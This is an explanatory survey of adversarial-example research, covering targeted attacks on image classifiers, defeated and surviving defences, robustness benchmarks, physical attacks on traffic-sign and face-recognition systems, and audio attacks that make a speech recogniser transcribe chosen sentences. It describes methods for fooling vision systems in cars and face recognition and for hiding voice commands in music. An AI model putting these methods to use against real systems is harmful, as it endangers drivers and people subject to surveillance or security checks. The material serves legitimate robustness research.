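The attacks succeeded on all 1,000 images tested from each collection. They had no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the success rate means little by itself, but the changes to photographs were very small. An L2 size of 0.96 on ImageNet is equivalent to changing about 60,000 of an image's 268,203 values by one grey level. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could give an image any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one grey level. The averages in the table are slightly larger, at about 1.5 levels for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely one.

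They also made the first targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier that changed as few pixels as possible. Reaching a random target class required changing 410 of about 89,000 pixels on average, and reaching the least likely class required changing 5,200.

A label chosen at random takes a larger change to reach than the easiest wrong label, and the gap grows with the number of classes. The L2 change was about 1.3 times as large on MNIST, twice as large on CIFAR-10 and three times as large on ImageNet. Among ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, one is likely to be very close to the image, while a random one may be far away. The CIFAR-10 ratio is probably somewhat inflated, because that network already misclassified about a fifth of the images, and for those the easiest wrong label needed no change.

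Carlini and Wagner judged by eye that the altered CIFAR-10 images looked the same as the originals. They didn't test whether other people would label the altered images differently, but it would be surprising if differences of one or two grey levels made people see a different kind of object.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed the attack partly to test defensive distillation, one of the most promising defences of the time. Distillation usually trains a small network to imitate a larger one. For the defensive version, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used two networks of the same size in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*.

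They trained the first network in the usual way, except that they divided its logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …).

They then trained the second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again at temperature T. A badly written 7 might have the label "60% 7, 40% 1", which contains more information than "7" alone. After training, they set T back to 1 and used the second network to classify new images. They expected this network to be smoother, so that small changes to an image would affect its output less.

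To test the defence, Papernot and colleagues took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used the saliency-map attack to try to give every image each of the nine wrong labels. The attack could change up to 112 input values. With the defence at a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The defence shrank the derivatives that attackers rely on by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

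But the derivatives had shrunk because the logits had grown. Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit of 5 and another class a logit of 0. To be equally confident at a temperature of 100, the network has to learn logits of 500 and 0. When the temperature returns to 1, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. That is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero, and its derivatives become zero too. An attack that relies on those derivatives can't use them to determine how to change the input. Yet multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which is the largest, so by itself it doesn't move the learned boundary.

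Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first showed that the defence fails by making small changes to the saliency-map attack, mainly dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the derivatives. Against a distilled MNIST network, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of attempts and changed an average of 36.4 pixels. On an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels, but the comparison is not quite fair because they had adapted the attack to distillation.

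Their later attack uses logits directly, so it doesn't need this correction. It succeeded on every image against distilled networks too. For a random target, the average L2 change was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 for the ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no protection. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the attack needed a change 80% larger, though still less than three grey levels per value. On MNIST, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed.

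Carlini and Wagner also fooled a distilled digit network without using its derivatives, by attacking an ordinary network with κ set to 40 and using the resulting images on the distilled one. This is strong evidence that distillation had hidden the errors rather than removed them. However, dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and they could not explain why.

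### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which teaches a network the correct labels of attacked images, has lasted much longer as a defence. Szegedy and colleagues tried it in 2013, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. They reduced a small network's error rate to below 1.2%, from 1.6% with a standard method. But Goodfellow and colleagues noted a year later that the search for altered images was too slow for large networks.

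Kurakin and colleagues made the approach practical for ImageNet by using the one-step attack. They replaced half of every batch of 32 training images with altered versions, each aimed at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows how often Inception v3 still gave the correct label when the attacker could change each value by up to 16 of 255 grey levels.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
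|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step attack towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated attack towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training also made the network more resistant to other one-step attacks, but it gave almost no protection against iterated ones. Training on iterated attacks didn't help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suspected that this kind of training might need much larger networks.

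They also found a reason to prefer targeted attacks for this kind of training. When they trained on untargeted one-step attacks, the network sometimes did better on altered images than on unaltered ones. The untargeted formula uses the correct label to compute the change, and the change was simple and regular enough for the network to learn to infer the label from it. They called this effect label leaking, and it disappeared when they aimed the attack at another class.

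Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, succeeded with iterated attacks on smaller images. They described adversarial training as a single problem with two parts:

choose the parameters θ that minimise the average of [the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ within the budget].

Here y is the correct label. The inner part is an untargeted attack, carried out with PGD. The outer part is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the largest possible loss is small for an image, no change within the budget can fool the network.

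PGD may miss the worst change, so a low loss during training does not prove that a network is safe. To see how serious this problem was, Mądry and colleagues attacked five images from each collection, using 100,000 random starting points for each image. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses for any one original were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on derivatives would do much better. Against their strongest untargeted attacks, their networks were more than 89% accurate on MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. They published both networks and invited others to break them.

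### Testing a model one target at a time

Later attacks lowered these figures only slightly, so the conjecture held up fairly well. One of the most effective came from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), which replaced the single untargeted search with a separate search for each wrong label. The test as a whole is still untargeted, because any error counts as a success.

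A search for "any wrong label" can fail because it follows whichever wrong class is currently ahead, even if that class can never win. Suppose an input has one feature, which the attacker can change by δ, from −1 to 1. Two wrong classes trail the correct one, and their logits minus the correct logit are

class 1: −0.5 + 0.4δ

class 2: −0.5 − 0.7δ.

The classifier never chooses class 1, whose score is 0.1 too low even at δ = 1. It chooses class 2 when δ is below about −0.71. An untargeted search that starts above 0 finds that class 1 scores higher than class 2, so it increases δ to favour class 1 and gets stuck at δ = 1. The search fails from half of all starting points, and two random starts both fail a quarter of the time. A search for class 2 decreases δ from any starting point and always finds the error.

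Gowal and colleagues proved that if the logits are linear within the budget, one search per wrong class always finds an error if one exists. Real networks aren't linear, but adversarially trained ones tend to be close to linear around the training images. The table compares the two kinds of search with equal computation. It shows the accuracy that remains after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

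| Network and L-infinity budget | Untargeted search | One search per target |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| Another CIFAR-10 network, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On MNIST, where the network was less linear, the untargeted search did slightly better. The differences are all below one percentage point, but they can affect comparisons between models. At a budget of 16/255, one of two ImageNet networks appeared more robust than the other under an untargeted search, but the two were about equal when each target was searched separately.

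A test also has to avoid being misled by large logits, as the early tests of distillation were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed a targeted loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It is

−(correct logit − target logit) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits).

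If four classes have logits of 6, 4, 2 and 0, with the first correct and the last the target, the loss is −6/5 = −1.2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss is still −1.2. The attacker raises this loss, which becomes positive when the target's logit exceeds that of the correct class.

Croce and Hein combined this attack with three others in a test called AutoAttack. Two of the four attacks try nine target classes in turn, and the others are an untargeted version of PGD and a random search that uses no derivatives. They applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. Its settings are fixed in advance, so a defence's designers can't make the defence look stronger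 by tuning the attack badly.

### How robust image classifiers are now

AutoAttack remains the standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench, a public collection of AutoAttack results, includes 98 CIFAR-10 models tested with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models tested with a budget of 4/255. The tests are untargeted because any wrong label counts as a failure, although AutoAttack finds some of the errors with targeted searches.

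*Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten of the CIFAR-10 models, which keep between 43.21% and 70.69% accuracy under this untargeted test at 8/255. The best of the ten dates from 2023, and RobustBench has newer models, so the current record may be higher. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of less than 5/255 to reach even the hardest target on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

A model's accuracy under untargeted attack also limits how often a targeted attack can succeed. If a model keeps 70.69% accuracy, then as far as the test could tell, those images can't be given any of the nine wrong labels. An attacker who wants one particular label could succeed on at most the other 29.31%, and probably on far fewer, because many of those images can be given only some other wrong label.

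Larger networks and more training data improve these scores, but there may be a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier research on CIFAR-10 which projected that accuracy under untargeted attack would level off near 90% at the usual budget of 8/255. None of the listed models has reached that score. One reason for the ceiling is that some altered images also fool people, so the original label may no longer be right.

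## Physical objects that carry a chosen label

In the attacks on photographs, the attacker set every pixel that the network received. An attacker who works through a camera can alter only an object in front of it, and the pixels also change with angle, distance and lighting, which the attacker doesn't control. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with colouring designed to make a standard ImageNet classifier label it a rifle despite these changes. They photographed it 100 times from many sides, and the classifier labelled 82 of the photographs "rifle".

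### Why a change made for one photograph fails

Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed copies of altered photographs could still fool a classifier through a phone camera. But they photographed the prints almost straight on, and other researchers found that slight changes in viewpoint often made the attack fail.

Very small changes to a digital image get lost when it is printed and photographed. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) attacked face-recognition networks. When the attack could alter any pixel of a face in a digital image, it changed each pixel by only 1.7 brightness levels on average, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

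A larger change can fail too, because each view combines the parts of an object's surface differently. Suppose an attacker can repaint two patches of a turtle, changing them by a and b, and that the rifle logit minus the turtle logit is

from the front: 4a − 2b − 1

from the side: −2a + 4b − 1.

The smallest change that closes the gap from the front is a = 0.2 and b = −0.1, with a length of 0.22. From the side, the same change widens the gap from 1 to 1.8. The smallest change that closes both gaps is a = b = 0.5, with a length of 0.71, so an attack that works from both views needs a change about three times as large.

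### Averaging over many views

Athalye and colleagues called their method expectation over transformation. Let x be the object's original colouring and x′ the altered one. Let t be a function that turns a colouring into the picture a camera would record under one combination of angle, distance, lighting and noise. The attacker chooses a range of such functions and looks for the x′ that maximises

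average of [log P(target | t(x′))] − λ × average of [distance between t(x′) and t(x)].

The first term rewards a high probability for the target label across the whole range. The second penalises visible changes, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The researchers measured the distance between the pictures rather than between the colourings, using a colour space where equal distances look about equally different to people.

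Averaging logarithms instead of probabilities can change which colouring the search selects. Suppose one colouring gives the target probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05 in two views, and another gives it 0.5 in both. The first has the higher average probability, 0.52 against 0.50, but the second has the higher average logarithm, −0.69 against −1.50. The search therefore selects a colouring that works moderately well in every view over one that works very well in some views and badly in others. The selected colouring is still not guaranteed to work in any single view, or in conditions outside the chosen range.

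Geometrically, the attacker must now place many points in the region of disagreement instead of one. A single colouring produces many pictures, and nearly all of them must lie where people see a turtle and the network's label is "rifle". A wider range of views spreads these pictures further apart, so it generally requires a larger change to the colouring. If the range is too wide, no change will work. For example, no colouring could keep a chosen label if the camera replaced every pixel with a random value.

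The search follows gradients, as in the attacks on photographs, but each step uses the gradient averaged over a sample of 40 views. In any one view, each pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the attacker can calculate the derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to those colours.

### How well the turtle worked

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. They first simulated attacks on 1,000 flat photographs, then on ten 3D models with 20 targets each. Finally, they printed two objects, the turtle and a baseball with "espresso" as its target.

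| Test | Views of each | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat photographs, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 3D models, simulated | 100 | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The flat photographs were an easier test because the simulation rotated them by at most 22.5 degrees either way, while the 3D models could face in any direction. The change per pixel was also about 100 times as large for the 3D models. Results varied widely among the 200 combinations of 3D model and target, and a few were much worse than the average.

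For the printed objects, the researchers widened the range to include camera noise, errors in the printed colours, and lighting from half to twice the normal brightness. The two objects show that such attacks are possible, but they are too few to estimate how often the attacks would work. The researchers photographed the objects while walking around them, so the views weren't a random sample. Athalye and colleagues judged that the altered objects were still clearly recognisable, although some changes were noticeable, but they don't report asking anyone else.

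When the turtle's label wasn't "rifle", it was most often "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The baseball's other labels included "coffee" and "bakery". These count as failures, but "revolver" would work as well as "rifle" for an attacker who only wanted a camera to report a weapon.

The method also defeats defences that randomly shift, resize or blur an image before classifying it, because an attacker can include those transformations in the average.

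### Spectacle frames that name another person

Sharif and colleagues put their patterns on spectacle frames. Nobody has to judge the true class here, because it is simply the identity of the person wearing them. The researchers distinguished two goals. In dodging, the wearer wants the network to name anybody else, and in impersonation, one particular other person. For a pattern r on the frames and a set of photographs x of the wearer, the two searches are

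dodging: maximise the sum of loss(x + r, wearer)

impersonation: minimise the sum of loss(x + r, chosen person).

Summing over many photographs of the wearer has the same purpose as averaging over views of the turtle. Two further terms keep the pattern smooth and its colours printable.

Three of the researchers tested the frames on two networks, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. Both networks had learned the researchers' faces and identified them correctly without the frames. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and varied their pose slightly over 30 to 50 photographs per session. The last column of the table gives the success rate when an identification also had to meet a confidence threshold.

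| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging succeeded at least 80% of the time for every wearer, while the success rate for impersonation ranged from 16% to 100%. Each wearer had only one randomly chosen target per network, so the results give little evidence of how common difficult pairs are. The number of people a network could recognize didn't determine success by itself, since two of the three impersonations on the larger network always succeeded. In a digital test on a third network, which could recognize 2,622 people, dodging always succeeded and impersonation succeeded 91.67%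 of the time. Sharif and colleagues suspected that some impersonations were harder because the network's regions for other people lay between the attacker and the target.

The confidence threshold stopped two of the six impersonations completely. It would not stop a wearer who only wants to go unrecognised, because that wearer succeeds whenever the system identifies nobody.

Some systems instead compare a face with each stored person separately, so a successful impersonator can match both the target and their own stored identity. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports that impersonation methods protect privacy only weakly when the test is whether the system still recognises the person.

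### A patch that works in almost any scene

The turtle's colouring suited one object, and each pair of frames suited one face. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would give any scene the same label, so they averaged over scenes too. They looked for the patch p that maximises

the average of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)).

Here A is the picture made by applying a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch and then placing it on photograph x at location l. The formula does not limit how visible the patch is.

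In one demonstration, the VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also inserted patches digitally at random places in 400 photographs for each patch size. A patch trained on four networks fooled a fifth far more reliably than a picture of a real toaster did. The printed patch also had some effect on a phone app that the researchers hadn't designed it for, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

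*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that the attack works partly because the classifier must give the whole picture one label. The patch acts as a "deep net toaster" that overrides the banana. Brown and colleagues gave a similar explanation, and expected a system that labels each object separately to report a toaster where the patch is and leave its other labels unchanged.

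This makes the true class harder to determine than it was for the turtle. If the sticker were a photograph of a toaster, "toaster" would be a defensible label for the scene, so the attack causes a clear error only if people looking at the sticker don't see a toaster.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered stop signs so that a network would label them as speed limit signs. They designed the alterations to work on average across simulated changes and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles. They included real photographs because simulations can miss subtle physical effects. They also confined the alterations to areas that looked like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

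The first network distinguished 17 common US signs with 91% accuracy. The researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. They counted only positions from which the network labelled an unaltered sign correctly. When the sign had black and white stickers in an abstract pattern, the network labelled it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. They then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack worked on 84.8% of the video frames they sampled. Another design, which looked like the words "love" and "hate", worked from only two-thirds of the positions. Against a second network, trained mainly on German signs, the attack produced the target label, "Speed Limit 80", from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames.

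In these tests, the researchers made the attack easier by cropping each image by hand so that the sign always filled the picture in the same way. When they cropped the images at random instead, the success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the first network and from 80% to 60% on the second. A car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can label it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another team tried the altered signs on detectors, which both find and label objects, and the signs didn't fool them. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of the method succeeded against a detector.

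Their results also show how much harder it is to get a chosen label than to cause any error with the same altered object.

| Object and target | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", random crops | 70% | 90% |
| Stop sign as "Speed Limit 80", random crops | 60% | 100% |
| Right-turn sign as "Stop" | 73.3% | 100% |
| Coffee mug as "cash machine" | 71.4% | 100% |

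The turtle's near misses received labels similar to the target, while those of the right-turn sign mostly received labels similar to the source. Three of the sign's four failures were classified as "Added Lane", another warning sign that looks similar. The printed pattern, which covered only the sign's arrow, had apparently moved these images out of the source region but not far towards "Stop".

### Easier ways to cause the same harm

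In their 2018 paper on realistic attackers, Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone would bother to make such objects. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can knock the stop sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so self-driving cars already have to cope with missing ones.

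Gilmer and colleagues argued similarly about the spectacle frames. At a checkpoint with a guard, an impostor would do better with a convincing disguise, which could fool both the guard and the network. The frames fool only the network, and the guard could compare the wearer with the stored picture of the person the network identifies. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attack that required an undetectable change and found none. They accepted that a subtle change might help an attacker deny responsibility or avoid discovery for longer. Sharif and colleagues made their frames inconspicuous for the same reason.

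This criticism mainly targeted research on defences against tiny changes, and the patch supports the criticism. In the patch paper, Gilmer and his co-authors argued that many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and that people who notice a patch may mistake it for art.

The objection is less convincing when the attacker needs a particular label. Knocking down a stop sign can't make a car register a speed limit. Covering the sign with a picture of a speed limit sign can, but human drivers would then see a speed limit sign too. An attacker who wants to mislead cars without alerting people needs an object that the car's classifier identifies differently than people do.

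Brown and colleagues noted that anyone could download and print a patch that someone else had designed, so some attacks can also spread in a way that vandalism can't. Ian Goodfellow, another co-author of the 2018 critique, disagreed with part of it for a related reason. He argued that for security, the share of the input space that a model gets wrong usually matters less than whether its errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models.

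Two papers from 2026 describe goals that an attacker couldn't achieve by knocking down a road sign. In one of them, *Beyond Crash*, the attacker tries to steer a vehicle in chosen directions rather than make it crash. The researchers programmed a test vehicle to drive straight ahead and showed it a sequence of patches on a phone screen. The vehicle followed the full sequence of chosen directions at both test locations.

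*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) describes an attempt to make an automatic plate reader report a number that the attacker chose, or at least misread the real one. The researchers required the attack to be legal on roads in Texas and used commercial AI coding tools to write all the code. Their use of these tools weakens the argument that such attacks take too much expertise, though they designed this one for a single car, plate and open-source reader. Gilmer and colleagues had raised a different objection, that a person may review the photograph before anyone has to pay a fine, but this wouldn't protect a system that tracks vehicles without human review.

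### Tests on commercial vehicles

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at a security conference in 2025, reported a much broader test in which such successes were rare. Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' method, and tried them on four recent car models from popular US brands. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the attacks on two surrogate models. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

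Only two combinations worked, both against stop signs on the same car, and both succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred the attacks between models. All these attacks tried to hide a sign rather than give it a chosen label, so they are only indirect evidence about targeted attacks.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a major reason for the low rate is the cars' memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second. They still remembered it a minute after it had disappeared, and forgot it only once they had driven past its position. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work throughout the approach, whereas a false sign needs to register only once. If the approach offers m chances to register a sign and the attack works on each with probability p, independently of the others,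 then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but makes a false one appear 97% of the time, whereas averaging over video frames would give 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of Eykholt and colleagues' method in this way, its success at hiding a sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

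Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. The surrogates probably differed too much from the models in most of the cars.

Making a detector report a chosen sign where there is none is a targeted attack whose source class is "no sign". In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that resembled logos or street art but that a detector would label as a particular sign. They tested the pictures on two commercial vehicles, with the picture either directly ahead or to one side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed the chosen sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing".

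The 97% and the 6.67% come from different attacks, cars and goals, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. Ma and colleagues needed the sign to register only once per run, so the cars' memory would have helped them. Their attack also transferred better between detectors. In simulation, an older attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector its designers had used, but at most 20.4% on seven others. Ma and colleagues' attack averaged 82.7% over all eight.

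Ma and colleagues also surveyed 121 people to check the true class of their pictures. Of these, 21% thought that the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, so for about a fifth of people the car's label wouldn't have been an error. Another experiment suggests that people rely mainly on the word "STOP" to recognise the sign, while detectors rely more on its shape and colour. When the researchers left the word out of the description from which they generated the pictures, only 19% of people's answers were "stop sign", but detectors still reported one 82% of the time. Leaving out the shape or the colour reduced the detectors' rate to 62% or 69% respectively.

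A self-driving car won't necessarily act on a sign that appears on its dashboard. In a driving simulator, the new attack made the car stop in all ten runs, while the older attacks never made it stop. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the car being too close to the older patterns to react by the time it detected them. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans ahead.

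Success rates can also fall because the simulated views don't match the real ones, and averaging over views can't fix this mismatch. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 scale model of a car. These rates were lower than in simulation, and the researchers attributed the drop to differences between the simulated scenes and the places where they took their photographs.

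### Tests on commercial face recognition

Attacks on face-recognition cameras have to work despite autofocus, sensor noise and unknown image processing, as well as the usual changes in lighting and angle. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) lists these obstacles and notes that researchers rarely test attacks on closed commercial cameras. It demonstrates patches that fool such cameras when people show them on a phone screen. The patches were made with surrogate models and are meant only for dodging. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a printed patch designed without access to the model's parameters usually made the wearer's face score as more similar to unrelated people than to the wearer. This is also dodging, because the attacker doesn't choose the other people.

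Commercial systems may also run anti-spoofing checks, which look for masks, photographs and screens. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that these checks can catch flat accessories, which are also less effective against commercial recognition. Three-dimensional printed surfaces did better, and got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recent physical attacks often need special equipment or a design made for one identity. Having to wear a custom-made surface over the face is close to wearing the ordinary disguise that Gilmer and colleagues recommended.

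*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a reflection, as in a nineteenth-century stage illusion, to blend another person's features into the camera's image, so the attacker doesn't have to wear anything. The paper reports a high success rate on five open-source models for both impersonation and dodging, and reports that the attack can get past anti-spoofing checks at the same time.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) tested impersonation on systems built on commercial services. The attacker buys access to the same service as the victim's system and selects a set of faces that together resemble as many people as possible. With 5 to 30 attempts, these faces succeeded roughly two to nine times as often as ordinary impostors. The absolute rates are still low. If a system wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, 30 ordinary attempts succeed about 0.3% of the time, and an eightfold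 improvement raises this to only about 2.4%. The spectacle frames succeeded much more often, but Sharif and colleagues had designed them with full knowledge of the network.

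## A recording transcribed as a chosen sentence

An attacker can try every label an image classifier has as a target, but a speech recogniser builds its output from characters or pieces of words and has far too many possible outputs to list. DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, divides a recording into 50 frames per second and outputs at most one character per frame. With 26 letters and a space, it could in principle transcribe one second of audio as any of more than 10⁷⁰ strings.

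Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as sentences of their choice. The source class here is the sentence that people hear, and the target class is the sentence the attacker wants in the transcript. Untargeted attacks are of little use in this setting because they count as successful even if they only change "sentence" to "sentense" in the transcript. Carlini and Wagner had full knowledge of the network, and they counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly.

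### One sentence, many alignments

An image classifier directly gives the probability of the target label, whereas DeepSpeech gives only the probability of each character in each frame of audio. Because people speak at different speeds, no fixed rule matches frames to characters. Carlini and Wagner therefore started with the loss used to train DeepSpeech, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which gives a probability for a whole sentence.

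CTC adds a blank symbol, written "–" here, to the alphabet. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, the recogniser merges consecutive repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. The sequence "aab––b" becomes "abb", whereas "aabbbb" becomes "ab". Any sequence that turns into a given text is called an alignment of that text.

Suppose a recording has three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

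| Frame | a | b | – |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The text "ab" has five alignments, and the probability of each is the product of its three symbols' probabilities:

| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| a a b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 |
| a b b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 |
| a – b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144 |
| a b – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054 |
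| – a b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054 |

The probability of "ab" is the sum, 0.468, and the loss is −log 0.468, or about 0.76. An attacker who wants "ab" can reduce the loss by making any of the five alignments more likely.

The number of alignments grows very quickly, reaching about 10⁴⁰ for a text of 50 characters and a recording of 100 frames (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*). The computer can avoid listing them all by merging those that have produced the same part of the text by the same frame. The loss also has a derivative, so the attacker can calculate how each of the 16,000 numbers in a second of audio affects the probability of the whole target sentence.

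### Loudness as a budget

Carlini and Wagner measured the change in decibels relative to the original recording:

loudness of δ = 20 × log₁₀(largest value in δ / largest value in x).

This is the L-infinity size on a logarithmic scale. A change at −20 dB peaks at a tenth of the recording's peak, and one at −40 dB at a hundredth. The attack minimises

|δ|² + c × CTC loss(x + δ, t),

while keeping the loudness of δ below a limit. Carlini and Wagner lowered this limit step by step, as in their L-infinity attack on photographs, until they could find no solution. One recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes if they made ten at once.

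Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of speech, and chose ten wrong sentences at random for each. All the attacks succeeded. The average loudness of the changes was −31 dB relative to the recording, so a typical change peaked at about 3% of the recording's peak. They compared this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. 95% of the changes were between −15 and −45 dB. As in their attack on photographs, they set no fixed limit on the size of the change, so *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) judges defences mainly by how much noise the attack has to add.

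Each extra character in the target made the change about 0.1 dB louder, so a target 50 characters longer would need a change about 5 dB louder, or 1.8 times as large. Longer original recordings made the attack easier, and the two effects seemed roughly to cancel out. The attack could make DeepSpeech output 50 characters per second, its maximum, but this took a change at −18 dB. At that rate every frame has to produce its own character, so the target has only one alignment.

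Using the CTC loss makes the perturbation larger than necessary. If the transcript is "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the search keeps making the A more like an A, although only the X needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which kept the alignment found in the first and ignored any frame where the desired symbol already scored highest. It also put more weight on characters that were hard to produce. The average perturbation fell to −38 dB, less than half its previous size.

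The quieter recordings worked reliably only if DeepSpeech used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. Beam search, the usual alternative, considers several alignments and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same text. Suppose the blank has probability 0.6 and "a" has probability 0.4 in each of two frames. Greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing, which has probability 0.36. But "a" has three alignments with a total probability of 0.64, so beam search can output "a" instead. With beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly.

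### Music and silence

The attack can also start from a recording without speech. Carlini and Wagner altered five-second clips of classical music until DeepSpeech transcribed them as chosen sentences, although the correct transcript is empty. This took up to four times as many steps as altering speech, and the average change was louder, at −20 dB. An attacker could use such a clip to give a voice assistant a command while people nearby hear only music.

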